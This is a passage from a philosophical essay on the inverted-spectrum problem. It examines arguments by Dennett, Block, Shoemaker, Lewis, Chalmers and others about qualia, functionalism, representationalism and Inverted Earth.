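A further operation, this time on Chase, brings the objection closer to step 2. Surgeons rearrange the nerves from his tongue so that sugar tastes salty and salt tastes sour. In time he adapts, calls sugar sweet again and returns to his old food preferences. Suppose that physiologists trace the adaptation to the process that compares present tastes with remembered ones. According to Dennett, two explanations remain possible. Perhaps sugar still tastes the way salt used to, and Chase doesn't notice because his memories have adjusted to match. Or perhaps the comparison with memory happens before the experience arises, so sugar tastes the way it did before the operation. The physiological findings fit both explanations, and Chase can't tell which is right because everything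 would seem the same to him either way.

### What Dennett's objection shows

If Dennett is right, neither the woman nor her doctors can find out whether tomatoes look to her at 40 the way grass did at 17. This is awkward for anyone who believes that people know their own qualia directly and can't be wrong about them. But the four steps require only that her colours could stay swapped while she relearned the words, not that anybody could find out. This is possible if the first of Dennett's two stories could be true of her. His objection defeats step 2 only if the two stories describe the same situation.

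Dennett thinks they don't, and calls his thought experiments an intensification of the verificationist argument against qualia. But the lack of a test to decide between two stories is, on its own, no better a reason to treat them as one story here than it was in Locke's case. Believers in qualia can also accept that people are sometimes wrong about their own experience. Block has replied that they should, and that they should let scientists investigate qualia, which may turn out to be physiological states. If so, one of the stories about Chase might fit a well-supported theory of taste much better than the other.

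Dennett answers in advance that physiologists can call some state in the pathway a "quale" if they like, but that Chase would then be no better acquainted with his qualia than with the temperature of the room. This seems a smaller loss than Dennett suggests, because the example of the coloured patches did not require people to remember their qualia accurately for six years.

Dennett's other argument doesn't depend on what anybody can find out. When Chase tells his wife that a taste hasn't changed but he no longer likes it, she replies that adding the dislike changes the experience. Dennett imagines a beer drinker who agrees with her, and who says he would never have kept drinking beer if it had kept tasting the way the first sip did. If he and Chase's wife are right, people's reactions to a taste are part of what the taste is like for them, and no quale stays the same while the reactions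 change.

This is a serious problem for step 3. By 60, the woman has to find tomatoes warm, appetising and a little like fire engines, as other people do. If such reactions help to make up what seeing red is like, tomatoes may look red to her again once she has acquired them all. Believers in inversion can reply that reactions might be only part of an experience. A man who comes to like beer, for example, doesn't find that it tastes of chocolate. Dennett admits this in the case of an imaginary pill that cures his loathing of cauliflower. He would say that the taste is "(sort of) the same", though he would resist saying that cauliflower tastes the way it used to.

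Dennett also compares colours with up and down. In experiments dating back to George Stratton's in 1896, people wore spectacles that turned the visual scene upside down, and after several days they adapted surprisingly well. Dennett asks whether such a person's visual field has turned the right way up again, or whether it is still upside down and the rest of the mind has turned over to match. He thinks the question needs an answer only on a naive view of vision, because a visual field is the right way up only in relation to how the person is disposed to react.

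Dennett may well be right about spectacles. Seeing a cup as above a saucer has a lot to do with where one would reach for it, so once the wearer reaches correctly and no longer feels that anything is odd, "upside down" may have nothing left to describe. With colour, it is less obvious what the way tomatoes look could consist in. Dennett would say that it consists in a great many small reactions, and he asks why colours should need different treatment. His opponents can cite the woman's own words at 18 and at 40 as a reason. She says that tomatoes look the way grass used to look, and she seems to be talking about neither her reactions nor her habits. The spectacles case suggests that one could explain such a remark away, but it doesn't show that one has to.

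### Comparing her with somebody else

The Frege-Schlick view, on which it makes no sense to compare qualia between people, is compatible with the first three steps, because the table compares the woman only with her younger self. It blocks step 4 and the short argument about Fred, which assumes that at any given time his quale is either the same as Nonvert's or different from it. Suppose that Ann's liking for coffee grew on Tuesday while Bob's stayed the same. If their likings have no common scale, it doesn't follow that they were ever unequal.

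One reply is that Wittgenstein's case already compares two people, because he expects us to be inclined to say that the man sees red where *we* see blue. Stern points out that Wittgenstein describes the swap as something that happens to someone else, and concludes that Wittgenstein did not hold the Frege-Schlick view. Wittgenstein's followers therefore can't easily use that view to stop the argument at step 4.

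Robert Stalnaker, who does hold this view, can restate Wittgenstein's remark. When the man's friends say that he sees red where they see blue, they may mean only that the sky now looks to him the way things he called "red" looked to him yesterday. This covers everything they have evidence for. It doesn't help with two people who have differed from birth, since colours have never looked different to either of them.

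Dennett raises a difficulty for Stalnaker from the other side. He imagines a machine that feeds one person's visual experience into another person's brain through a cable. The recipient reports everything correctly except that she says the sky is yellow and the grass red, which seems to show that the two people's qualia differ. Then a technician turns the plug round, and she reports that the sky is blue and the grass green. No one can say which way round the plug should go without relying on the two people's reports, the same evidence the inquiry started from. Dennett adds that memory is a cable of this kind, connecting a person with her own past, and that the surgeon who reversed the links in memory turned its plug round.

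If that is right, comparisons within one person are no more secure than comparisons between two. Shoemaker and Dennett agree on this, but Shoemaker accepts both kinds of comparison and Dennett rejects both. Stalnaker accepts only comparisons within one person, so he needs memory to be a better basis for comparison than a cable between two heads. He can say that it is, because memory that nobody has tampered with provides a natural standard, whereas there is no normal way to connect the cable. This is a real difference in how people can make a comparison, but it isn't clear why it should determine whether there is anything to compare.

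### Innocuous and dangerous inversions

In the case in Wittgenstein's notes, which Block calls innocuous, the way colours look to one person changes, and the change shows in what he says. In the inversion that Block calls dangerous, two people both respond normally to colours and both call the tomato red, but their experiences differ. In *Wittgenstein and Qualia*, he says that accepting the innocuous kind opens the way to accepting the dangerous kind.

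Block thinks the dangerous case provides an argument for qualia, which makes it a danger to philosophers who reject them. In that paper, he uses "qualia" to mean contents of experience that natural language cannot fully capture. In the innocuous case, the man reports the difference himself in ordinary colour words. In the dangerous case, Invert and Nonvert describe everything in the same words all their lives, so "looks red" leaves out whatever differs between them. The argument shows that ordinary descriptions of how coloured things look can miss a difference, but it doesn't show that words can't state the difference at all.

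Like Shoemaker, Block reads Wittgenstein's worry about "use" as a demand for verification, and according to Stern he argues that the dangerous hypothesis can meet that demand. The woman's behaviour at 60 doesn't reveal the change, but her old friends may remember what she said at 18, and a doctor may have recorded which wires were crossed. Such evidence would satisfy most verificationists that her case makes sense, unless they agree with Dennett about what happened as she adapted.

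Stern sees no good reason to equate having a use with having a procedure for verification, since people use jokes and orders without verifying them. He explains the difference between the two cases by a comparison with Descartes. The senses sometimes mislead us, which is a reason to doubt some of what we perceive but not all of it, because we discover the mistakes by trusting the senses on other occasions. Similarly, we understand the man in the notes because we take for granted what he means by "red" and "blue". If everyone else might always have seen something quite different, Stern thinks, we might well ask how we know what they mean by those words. John Canfield goes further and holds that the dangerous case conflicts with the innocuous one instead of following from it.

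The comparison with Descartes seems weaker for colours than for the senses. The man tells his friends that today's coals look the way yesterday's sky looked. He would be right even if yesterday's sky had looked different to him than it did to them. Widespread inversion would undermine only his friends' further conclusion that the coals now look to him the way the sky looks to them. A difference between people also doesn't require most of them to be normal. If half of humanity had one experience on seeing red things and half had another, neither half would be mistaken about anything. They could also all mean the same by "red", as believers in inversion already accept.

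Canfield's other complaint is that Block assumes what he sets out to prove. Canfield illustrates this with a deliberately crude diagram of the innocuous case as Block imagines it: two people, their reports about a coloured object, and a thought bubble attached to each head with a sensation inside it. Wittgenstein's story contains the people and the reports but no bubbles. Canfield also thinks that Block's premises rest on intuitions, some about the physiology of sight, and that Wittgenstein would treat these intuitions as signs of what people are inclined to say, not as evidence that it is true.

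Ma (2021), in *The Inverted Spectrum, Qualia, and Wittgenstein's Grammatical Analysis*, also charges Block with begging the question. Almagro Holgado denies that Wittgenstein was inconsistent in allowing one kind of inversion while opposing qualia. On this reading, Wittgenstein's remarks are about the grammar of words for perception, meaning the rules for using them.

The charge seems unfair to the first two steps, which don't need thought bubbles. They involve only a change in how things look to someone, which Wittgenstein's man reports himself and the woman still reports at 40. In step 3, for the first time, there is supposed to be a difference in how things look to her that nothing she would say reveals. Canfield can reasonably ask what entitles Block to assume that her colours stay swapped once she has forgotten the change. Block has to answer that forgetting how tomatoes used to look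 does not normally affect how they look now. That is plausible, though less so if her reactions have to change as well.

### When two experiences are the same

Block and Dennett disagree about what would make it true that tomatoes look to the woman at 60 as grass looked to her at 17. Block thinks this depends on the experiences themselves, and perhaps on her brain states, whatever she is disposed to say about them. He treats what she says as evidence that can be misleading. Dennett thinks that once we have described all her reactions, including her judgements about the past, there is no further fact about whether the experiences are the same. He takes cases of brain damage to suggest that the ordinary idea of a quale would not tell us which reactions matter most. One patient could match colours and sort them without error, but could not name them and did not notice that anything was wrong.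 Dennett reports that philosophers disagree about how to describe such patients' qualia, though each often finds the answer obvious.

On Wittgenstein's approach, "the same experience" has a sense where people have a use for it, as they do when someone reports a change and his other behaviour fits the report. Wittgenstein's followers seem to have a possible compromise here, which Stern and Canfield do not discuss. His followers could accept that the woman's colours are still swapped at 60, because what she said at 18 gives the claim its sense, but reject the claim that someone has differed from birth if that person has never said anything of the kind.

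But suppose that a second woman was born with the same crossed wiring that the first has had since she was 18. At 60, they respond to colours and describe tomatoes in the same way. According to the compromise, it is true that the first woman's colours are swapped, but it makes no sense to say so of the second. History can affect what we call something. For example, a mark on the skin is a scar only if it came from a wound, even if a birthmark looks just like it. But what tomatoes look like to someone now does not seem to depend on what happened to her forty years ago, except through the effects it left in her.

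## Whether functional role settles what an experience is like

Functionalists can agree that a person's past matters to her experience only through the effects it left in her. They add that an experience's functional role makes it an experience of red. On this view, if the woman with crossed wires is in a state at 60 with the same role that her experience of tomatoes had at 17, she has the same kind of experience. Believers in inversion deny that having the same role guarantees this.

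### Defining red by its place in a network

A functionalist definition of the experience of red starts from commonly known facts about it. Ripe tomatoes and blood cause the experience in people with normal sight in daylight. It leads them to group a tomato with strawberries rather than cucumbers, and leads English speakers to say "red" when asked the colour. It is more like the experience of orange than the experience of green.

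The comparison with orange and green creates a difficulty, because definitions of those experiences would mention red in turn. Shoemaker (1975), in *Functionalism and Qualia*, describes a way round this that he adapts from the philosopher David Lewis. It defines all the states together:

1. Write the commonplaces as one long sentence.
2. Replace every name of a mental state with a letter, such as *x* for the experience of red, *y* for orange and *z* for green.
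3. State that exactly one set of states makes the sentence true.
4. Define the experience of red as the state that takes the place of *x* in that set.

With only three colours, the sentence would say roughly that tomatoes cause *x*, carrots cause *y* and grass causes *z*, that these states lead people to say "red", "orange" and "green", and that *x* is more like *y* than like *z*. A full version would also need a definition of "more like", and letters for beliefs and desires, because someone who sees a tomato says "red" only if she wants to answer. The commonplaces don't all have to be exactly true. Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, allows that something can deserve the name of a colour even if it fits the colour's role imperfectly, and a functionalist can say the same about experiences.

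Two systems can behave alike without sharing such a network. For example, two machines could each look at up to ten chips, all red or green, and report after every chip but the first whether it matches the one before. Machine A stores the colour of the latest chip and compares the next chip with it. Machine B instead looks up the sequence so far in a table of all 2,044 possible sequences of two to ten chips, with the right answer beside each. The machines always give the same answers. But any red chip puts A in a single state that leads it to report "same" if another red chip follows, whereas B has only a different place in its table for each sequence.

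A behaviourist has to treat the two machines alike, but a functionalist doesn't. According to Block's *Troubles with Functionalism*, functionalists object that behaviourism ascribes mental properties to things that lack them. So a counterexample to functionalism needs an inversion in which both the behaviour and the networks match.

### Block and Fodor's argument

Ned Block and Jerry Fodor were the first to use inversion against functionalism. In *What Psychological States are Not* (1972), they were mainly attacking Hilary Putnam's proposal that mental states are like the states of an abstract computing machine. A table specifies each of the machine's states by the outputs and further states that it leads to, with their probabilities. Applied to colour, the argument runs:

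1. If functionalism is true, two people whose states have the same functional role are in the same kind of mental state.
2. Invert's and Nonvert's experiences of a tomato could have the same functional role but different qualia.
3. Experiences with different qualia are different kinds of mental state.
4. So functionalism is false.

Block and Fodor used pain as their example. They thought it reasonable to say that nothing would be a pain unless it felt like one, even if it had all of pain's usual connections to other mental states. But they treated the argument as a prima facie objection and suggested two ways functionalists could answer it.

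A functionalist could reject premise 2 by saying that, as a matter of natural law, anything that changed a state's quale would also change its role. Block and Fodor thought it might be best to wait and see whether this is true. Or she could reject premise 3 by saying that psychologists may ignore any difference in qualia that makes no functional difference. Pain would then feel quite different to different people. But a state might have the role of pain and no quale at all, and she would then have to say that someone who felt nothing was in pain, which Block and Fodor found totally unacceptable.

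Shoemaker objected to both answers. If the experience of red is the state with a certain role, the two couldn't be separated even in a world with different laws of nature, so a law that keeps them together in ours is not enough to make them identical. And even if qualia are ignored when classifying pains, they can still matter to other mental states. Having a sensation that feels exactly like one's most recent headache is a mental state too, and it would be contradictory to say that qualia don't matter to whether someone is in it.

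Another of Block and Fodor's objections to Putnam makes it harder to say what premise 2 means by "the same functional role". Suppose one person is most likely to say "damn" on stubbing a toe and another "darn". If every difference in output counts, they have different kinds of pain. By that standard, Nonvert and his neighbour would probably never share a colour experience either, since tomatoes might remind only one of them of a school tie. A functionalist therefore has to define roles loosely enough for ordinary people to share them. But the looser the roles, the easier it is to believe that two people could share one and differ in their qualia.

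### Whether imagining a duplicate shows that one is possible

A functionalist need not grant premise 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody has worked out a detailed functionalist theory of any mental state, and that a realistic one would be extremely complicated. So when people imagine Invert and Nonvert, they mostly imagine matching behaviour, and they can't check whether the two would match in every functional respect.

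Block and Fodor supported the premise by saying that the usual verificationist arguments fail to show that inversion is incoherent. That supports the claim that the hypothesis makes sense, but it doesn't follow that inversion is possible. The hypothesis that gold has an atomic number other than 79 also makes sense, even though gold couldn't have a different one.

Intuition might provide the missing support. Many people find no contradiction in the story and also feel that they can see it could be true. An objection in the encyclopedia is that intuitions of this kind also support the possibility of zombies (functional duplicates of conscious people that have no experience at all), thinking rocks and minds without bodies. A functionalist regards all of these as impossible. If such intuitions are good evidence, the possibility of zombies refutes functionalism more simply, because that argument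 doesn't require working out which colours to swap.

Ross describes a further case that intuition seems to allow. An operation swaps how colours look to a woman. Decades later, her surgeon discovers that her brain has completely reversed the operation's changes, yet tomatoes still look to her the way grass used to. If this is possible, physical sameness doesn't guarantee sameness of qualia either. Block and Shoemaker both think qualia are physical properties of the brain, so they have to reject the case and explain why we should trust intuition about functional duplicates but not about physical ones.

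This complaint doesn't refute premise 2. A dualist will accept zombies, and a functionalist can't call them absurd without relying on the theory in dispute. But the complaint does suggest that the inverted spectrum adds little unless someone can explain why inversion is possible and zombies are not. One could argue that inversion is closer to real biology, but this depends on whether human colour experience is symmetrical enough for a swap that leaves every function unchanged.

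In *On the Coherence of Inversion*, Littlejohn criticises an attempted proof that behaviourally undetectable inversion is impossible for proving too much, and argues that someone attracted to functionalism may rightly remain agnostic. That seems reasonable, since neither imagination nor the available theories can settle whether the networks would match.

### Shoemaker's partial functionalism

Shoemaker is one of the few philosophers who think spectrum inversion is possible but zombies are not. He argues that functional role settles whether a state has qualia and how similar a person's qualia are to one another, but not which qualia the person has.

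Shoemaker's argument against zombies starts from the fact that people notice how they feel. Pain tends to make a person believe that she has a certain kind of sensation, which she dislikes. Any state with the same functional role would tend to produce such a belief too. If a state could do this without having a quale, nobody could ever know from introspection or behaviour that people have qualia. Yet people evidently know how they feel and talk about it, so Shoemaker concludes that a functional duplicate couldn't lack what they are talking about.

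He denies that this is verificationism, because he is not saying that every meaningful claim must be testable. But he does assume that people can know about a feature of their own minds only if it affects what the mind does. Someone who thinks zombies are possible can reject that assumption and say that people are acquainted with their qualia whether or not those qualia have any effects. She then has to explain why a zombie is wrong to believe it has qualia, when it is just as sure as she is.

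The argument also needs functionalists to be able to define beliefs about qualia. Shoemaker thinks they can't define the belief that one has this particular quale, but that they can define the belief that one has some quale or other. His definition of seeing something as blue works in the same way. A person sees a thing as blue if:

- colours regularly produce certain states in her, and similar colours produce similar states;
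- something blue has now put her in whichever of these states blue produces in her;
- she therefore believes that there is something blue in front of her.

The definition requires a quale without specifying which one. Invert and Nonvert can both meet it, although blue things put them in different states. Shoemaker admits that the definition needs adjusting for someone who knows that blue things look green in a certain light.

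The word "similar" still needs a functional definition. Shoemaker suggests that what makes two of a person's experiences similar is that they tend to make her believe that the objects she is looking at are similar. This isn't circular, because the belief is about objects, such as tomatoes and strawberries, not about experiences. Likewise, different experiences tend to make her believe that the objects differ. If this definition works, function fixes the pattern of similarities but still allows a swap that preserves it, such as exchanging each hue with its opposite on a circle of four.

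Shoemaker argues that such a swap is possible by describing a man called George, for whom the look of colours changes in stages. He divides the spectrum into six sections, A to F, and assumes for convenience that human colour experience is symmetrical. At each stage, two sections trade places in how they look to George, and the order of colours within each is also reversed.

| Stage | How sections A to F look, in terms of how they looked at first | Does George judge similarities as other people do? |
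|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D E F | Yes |
| 2 | F B C D E A | No |
| 3 | F E C D B A | No |
| 4 | F E D C B A | Yes |

At stage 2, George easily tells apart shades on either side of the line between A and B, which he once found hard to distinguish and other people still do. His friends therefore don't have to rely on his word that something has happened. By stage 4 his judgements of similarity are back to normal, but he says that every colour looks the way its opposite once did. Shoemaker thinks that the evidence for the three partial changes adds up to evidence for a complete inversion.

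Shoemaker's series of changes adds up to a complete reversal only if we rely on George's memory. If a complete reversal preserves all similarities, as the case requires, then George's sorting at stage 2 fits another explanation equally well, since A and F may have stayed as they were while the four sections between them reversed. B and E would then have returned to normal at stage 3, and C and D at stage 4, leaving George exactly where he began. Only his reports of which sections changed support Shoemaker's version, and Dennett would ask whether George's memory had changed instead.

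Shoemaker's definition of similarity also works only within one person, because it depends on experiences that someone has at the same time or can remember and compare. To extend it to two people, he considers whether they could merge into a single person who remembered both lives. The merged person could say whether tomatoes had looked the same to both. Nobody knows whether such a merger is possible, and a defender of the Frege-Schlick view could say that it would create a standard of comparison that did not exist before.

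According to Ross, Shoemaker's later view is that the particular qualia someone has are properties of their brain. The philosopher Austen Clark hopes to avoid identifying qualia with brain properties. He thinks that a scientific account of how colour experiences resemble each other, based on processes inside the head, would also explain what each one is like. Critics reply that two people's colour experiences could have all the same resemblances and still be inverted. Against Shoemaker, they say that a description of a brain state doesn't seem to explain why it has one quale and not another. The lack of an explanation is a bigger problem for Clark, because he claimed that the resemblances would provide one, whereas Shoemaker could be right about what a quale is even if nobody can explain why.

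### Lewis on the madman and the Martian

Lewis also combined functional roles with brain states, but differently. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), he imagined a madman whose pain is caused by exercise on an empty stomach and makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers. He also imagined a Martian who reacts to injury just as people do, but whose pain consists in the inflation of small cavities in his feet. Lewis wanted a theory on which both are in pain. A theory based only on the role of a person's own states leaves out the madman, and one that identifies pain with a human brain state leaves out the Martian.

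David Lewis's solution was that someone is in pain if he is in the state that plays the role of pain in the appropriate population. Ideally, that population should be our own, since "pain" is our word. It should also be a natural kind, such as a species, and the individual should be a typical member of it. The Martian's own species meets all of these conditions except being our population. The madman is an exception among human beings, but he is in the state that plays the role of pain in most of them.

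Colour experiences can be treated in the same way. Suppose that when Invert looks at a tomato, she is in the brain state that grass produces in most people. If the appropriate population is humanity, she is an exception like the madman and has an experience of green. But if the appropriate population is people like her, perhaps because the condition is hereditary, she is a normal member and has an experience of red. Lewis thought that it could be right to give either description, though not both at once, and that this explained why nobody had found a persuasive answer to the old problem of inverted spectra.

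People who believe in qualia will feel that this leaves out what tomatoes look like to Invert. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) denies that he has left anything out. He argues that pain is a feeling, so a theory of which states are pains is already a theory of which states feel painful. He compares leaving out how pain feels to deciding whether a number is composite while ignoring what factors it has.

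Lewis considers the objection that a person who tastes Vegemite, a yeast spread, for the first time learns something that no amount of science could have taught her. He answers that she gains abilities, such as recognising and imagining the taste, but no information. If she gained a special kind of information, there would have to be possibilities that match in every respect materialists recognise but still differ in some other way. A colour inversion between physical duplicates would be such a possibility, so Lewis has to reject it.

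On Lewis's theory, if Invert's relatives gradually came to outnumber everyone else, her experience of tomatoes could change from one of green to one of red without any change in her eyes, brain or behaviour. Lewis could reply that only the right description of her had changed. That would be easy to accept for words such as "normal", but what a tomato looks like to her at a given moment does not seem to depend on how many people are like her.

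Elliott, in *Of Mice and Madmen*, raises a problem about individuals in large populations. Suppose that brain state 1 plays the role of seeing red in millions of people and state 2 plays the role of seeing green. We can define an artificial state that everyone is in when they are in state 1, except for one man, Lennie, who is in it when he is in state 2. This artificial state has almost exactly the same typical causes and effects as state 1, because one man makes no appreciable difference to what is typical. A theory based only on typical roles therefore can't determine whether Lennie is seeing red or green, and the same problem arises for anyone else. Elliott thinks that functionalists should refine Lewis's theory rather than reject it, perhaps by preferring natural states to artificial ones. That would help with Lennie's case, but it wouldn't settle which population to use for Invert.

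### Chalmers's dancing qualia

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, sets aside what is logically possible and asks what the laws of nature allow. He calls two systems functional isomorphs if their parts can be matched one to one, so that corresponding parts are in corresponding states and affect each other in the same ways. The match must be detailed enough to fix everything the systems are disposed to do. For a brain, matching neuron by neuron would probably be enough. Chalmers argues that isomorphs have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. With Nonvert in the part that Chalmers gives himself, his argument runs:

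1. Suppose that natural law allows isomorphs to have different qualia. A tomato looks red to Nonvert, but his silicon isomorph has the quale that Nonvert gets from blue things.
2. Imagine a row of systems between them, with silicon chips replacing another tenth of the neurons each time. Every chip does exactly the job of the neuron it replaces.
3. Some pair of neighbours in the row must have noticeably different qualia, because ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue. For simplicity, suppose that Nonvert is one of the pair and a system called Bill is the other, and that Bill has the blue quale.
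4. Surgeons copy the silicon circuit that distinguishes Bill from Nonvert. They install it in Nonvert's head as a backup, with a switch that can put either circuit in control.
5. While the backup is idle, the tomato still looks red to Nonvert. When somebody flips the switch, he becomes just like Bill, apart from some disconnected neurons, so he now has the blue quale. Flipping the switch back and forth makes his qualia "dance".
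6. Nonvert notices nothing, however closely he attends. The silicon circuit affects the rest of his brain exactly as the neurons would have done, so he doesn't say or believe anything that he wouldn't have said or believed otherwise.
7. It is very implausible that a rational person could miss such a large change while paying full attention. So the supposition in step 1 is probably false.

Chalmers limits the replacement to a small part of the brain because switching half the brain might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. He admits that the argument doesn't rule out a swap between shades so close that the whole change would go unnoticed anyway, or one at the edge of vision where Nonvert isn't attending. It also doesn't cover isomorphs that differ only in their pasts, because a switch can't change anyone's history. But Chalmers finds it implausible that the past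 could affect qualia without leaving a trace in the body.

If the argument succeeds, it supports the claim that functional sameness guarantees sameness of qualia as a matter of natural law, an answer Block and Fodor thought might have to wait for evidence. It doesn't make inversion logically impossible. Chalmers thinks dancing qualia are intelligible, and his argument starts from the empirical fact that some physical systems have experiences. On the resulting view, which he calls nonreductive functionalism, functional organisation determines experience but need not be identical to it, so a dualist could accept the view too. Shoemaker's point about identity still applies, because a law connecting roles with qualia does not define what red is like in terms of roles.

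The main objection is to step 7. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that if the signal from the back of the brain to the front stays exactly the same, it is not at all absurd to suppose that introspection would miss a real change in experience. The processes that would have to detect the change receive the same input as before.

This objection seems strong to me. People usually notice large changes in how things look, but those changes also affect what they can say, remember and compare. Chalmers's case removes all such effects, so everyday experience gives little guidance about it. Running the experiment wouldn't help either because, as Chalmers himself says, everyone knows in advance that the subject would report a constant red.

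Chalmers's best reply is that if a change of material could alter qualia unnoticed, everyone's colour experiences might be changing now, because the molecules in a working brain change constantly while its organisation stays much the same. A believer in inversion could answer that only some physical changes matter, for instance a change in the kind of cell but not the replacement of one molecule by another like it. Chalmers sees no principled place to draw that line. Neuroscience might eventually suggest one, but it could not rely on what subjects say about their colours.

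Even if Chalmers is right, his conclusion applies only to people whose brains match in fine functional detail. Two ordinary people can agree about the colour of every tomato and paint chart without matching in that way. Their agreement would be evidence of matching qualia only if it showed that the relevant parts of their brains were organised alike, but machines A and B agreed about every chip without being organised alike.

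## Whether a shared world and language settle what colour experience represents

Agreement about tomatoes may be poor evidence about how two people's brains are organised, but it could still settle what their experiences represent. Many philosophers accept externalism about content, the view that what a mental state represents depends partly on things outside the person's head. Hilary Putnam argued for it with a story about Twin Earth, a planet where the stuff in lakes and taps looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. When someone on Earth thinks that water is wet, she is thinking about water. Her double on Twin Earth says the same words to herself but is thinking about the other stuff, and nothing inside their heads accounts for the difference.

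Externalists about colour usually rely on two connections with the outside world. The first is causal. On this view, a state of Invert's visual system represents red because red things reliably produce it. Similarly, red chips put the simulated agent P into state 1 and Q into state 2, so those two states represent the same colour, regardless of how the agents are wired. The second connection is linguistic. Invert learned "red" in a community that uses it for red things, so the word means red when she says it, and the beliefs she expresses with it are about red.

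Externalism is probably the strongest modern form of the idea that a shared world settles what colours look like. It extends reasoning similar to premise 2 of the original argument, that public use fixes what colour words mean, from words to experiences, and externalists don't have to say that talk of private differences is senseless.

A cucumber under a red lamp may produce in Invert the state that tomatoes usually produce. If that state represented everything that caused it, it would represent "red things or cucumbers under red lamps" and could never be mistaken. Externalists therefore appeal to the causes a state has in normal conditions, or to whatever it evolved to indicate. If somebody wears colour-swapping lenses for fifty years, a state's normal cause may no longer be what it evolved to indicate.

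### Whether Invert sees the tomato correctly

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three reasons to think Invert sees the colours of things correctly. First, her colour vision is as useful as Nonvert's for telling things apart and finding them again, so it would be arbitrary to say she is the one who gets colours wrong. Second, red things have reliably caused the same kind of event in her brain since birth. Third, when she says strawberries look red to her, she means that they look red, so if they didn't, she would have been wrong all her life about how things look to her.

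Suppose these reasons are good, and the tomato looks red to both people. As long as their experiences of it have the same content, representationalism implies that they have the same qualia, and the inversion disappears. If the inversion remains, experience has a side that content leaves out. Opponents of representationalism think it does remain, and argue as follows:

1. Neither Invert nor Nonvert misperceives the tomato's colour.
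2. The tomato is red and no other colour.
3. So the tomato looks red to both of them.
4. If representationalism is true, the difference in their qualia is due to a difference in the colours that their experiences represent the tomato as having.
5. There is no such difference, so representationalism is false.

The argument assumes that the case is possible, but it doesn't require the inversion to be undetectable. It still works if tests in a colour laboratory could reveal Invert's inversion, as long as she sees tomatoes correctly and calls them "red". This makes the argument easier to defend than Block and Fodor's argument against functionalism, which needs two people whose states match in functional role.

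*Inversion against intentionalism* (intentionalism is another name for representationalism) mentions the option of denying that two sufficiently similar people could have different qualia. Taking this option means choosing the first side of the fork. The position is consistent, but externalism supports it only if representationalism is true, because shared surroundings show at most that the two experiences represent the same colour.

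Representationalists more often reject step 1. Michael Tye finds it acceptable to say that Invert is mistaken about the content of her own experience, and that the tomato looks green to her although she sincerely says it looks red. Ross reports that David Armstrong held a similar view. If a population were divided equally between people like Invert and people like Nonvert, Armstrong thought, one half would misrepresent colours even though nobody could tell which half by asking what is normal. The objects' colours would determine which half was wrong, because those colours don't depend on anybody's mind.

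Ned Block replies with what he calls the Principle of Normality, that normal perceivers in normal conditions see things correctly. By "normal perceivers" he means people who acquired colour words in the normal way, as Invert did. Armstrong would reject the principle, since he doesn't think error consists in departing from what is normal.

We can use an object's colour to judge whether an experience is accurate only if we know what the experience represents, just as surveying a village cannot settle whether a cross on a map stands for a church or a hospital. If an experience represents whatever reliably causes it, both halves of Armstrong's population represent tomatoes as red, because red things cause their states equally reliably. A representationalist who says that half of them are wrong needs a different theory of content. Ross similarly argues that the charge of misperception is hard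 to make convincing without an independent theory of representation or of colour, and that all such theories are controversial. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon put the burden of proof on the other side, arguing that nobody has shown that content would stay the same if qualia were swapped. They may be right that there is no proof, but it is hard to accept that half of humanity might see every tomato as green while calling it "red" and never find out.

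### Extra properties, other ways of presenting red, and relative colours

Shoemaker accepts that the tomato looks red to both people and rejects step 4. He thinks that experiences represent both colours and what he calls appearance properties, which English has no words for. Invert's and Nonvert's experiences both represent the tomato as red, but they represent it as having different appearance properties. Neither person is wrong, because the tomato has both properties. In a 1994 version of the view, an object had an appearance property only while it was producing an experience with a certain quale in somebody looking at it, so a tomato would lose the property when nobody was looking. Shoemaker later also counted dispositions to produce such experiences as appearance properties, and a tomato can keep those in the dark.

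This saves representationalism as the report has defined it, since a difference in qualia now comes with a difference in content. But it seems to reverse the order of explanation that many representationalists wanted. They hoped to explain qualia by what experiences represent, and representation by causes, whereas appearance properties are defined by the qualia that objects produce. This is less of a problem for Shoemaker, who never hoped to explain qualia that way.

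David Chalmers looks for the extra difference in how an experience presents a colour. The idea comes from Frege's work on names. Someone can believe that Michael Caine is a Cockney without believing that Maurice Micklewhite is, although they are the same man, because the two names present him in different ways. Likewise, Invert's and Nonvert's experiences could present red in different ways. It is hard to say what these ways are. One natural description of Invert's is "the colour that normally gives me experiences like this", which again relies on her qualia. Chalmers can accept that, but a representationalist who wants to explain qualia in terms of content can't.

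Jonathan Cohen defends relativism about colour, on which the tomato is red relative to Nonvert and green relative to Invert, so they can represent it differently without either being mistaken. Byrne illustrates this with his tomato on a train. The tomato is moving, and neither the passenger nor the person on the platform is mistaken about its motion, but it doesn't follow that it looks to both as if it is moving. Relativists think the step from 1 and 2 to 3 fails in the same way.

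Shoemaker found relativism implausible. He wrote that if everybody's colour qualia swapped overnight, nobody could seriously maintain that grass would then be red. Relativists can answer that grass would be red only relative to people after the swap. But they also have to explain ordinary colour talk. They hold that the tomato is green relative to Invert, yet Invert calls it "red" and everyone, including the relativists, thinks Invert has used the word correctly. The public word "red" must therefore stand for something other than the relative colour that distinguishes Invert's experience from Nonvert's.

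Shoemaker, Chalmers and Cohen disagree about what to add to content, but each adds something that can differ between two people who share the same surroundings and use "red" in the same way. If any of them is right, representationalism can be true even if shared surroundings and language don't settle what tomatoes look like.

### Inverted Earth

The thought experiment in Block's *Inverted Earth* (1990) changes a person's surroundings instead of the person. Block credited the example to Gilbert Harman, according to the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Inverted Earth is just like Earth except that everything has the complementary colour. The sky is yellow, grass is red and fire hydrants are green. The language is inverted too, so people there use "blue" for yellow and "red" for green. To order yellow paint from Inverted Earth, a customer on Earth would have to ask for "blue"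 paint.

One night, scientists drug Nonvert and put lenses behind his eyes that swap each colour with its complement. They also change his body's pigments so that his own hands won't startle him, and leave him in the bed of his counterpart on Inverted Earth. In the morning, he notices no difference, because the lenses make the yellow sky affect his brain the way a blue sky used to, and his neighbours call it "blue".

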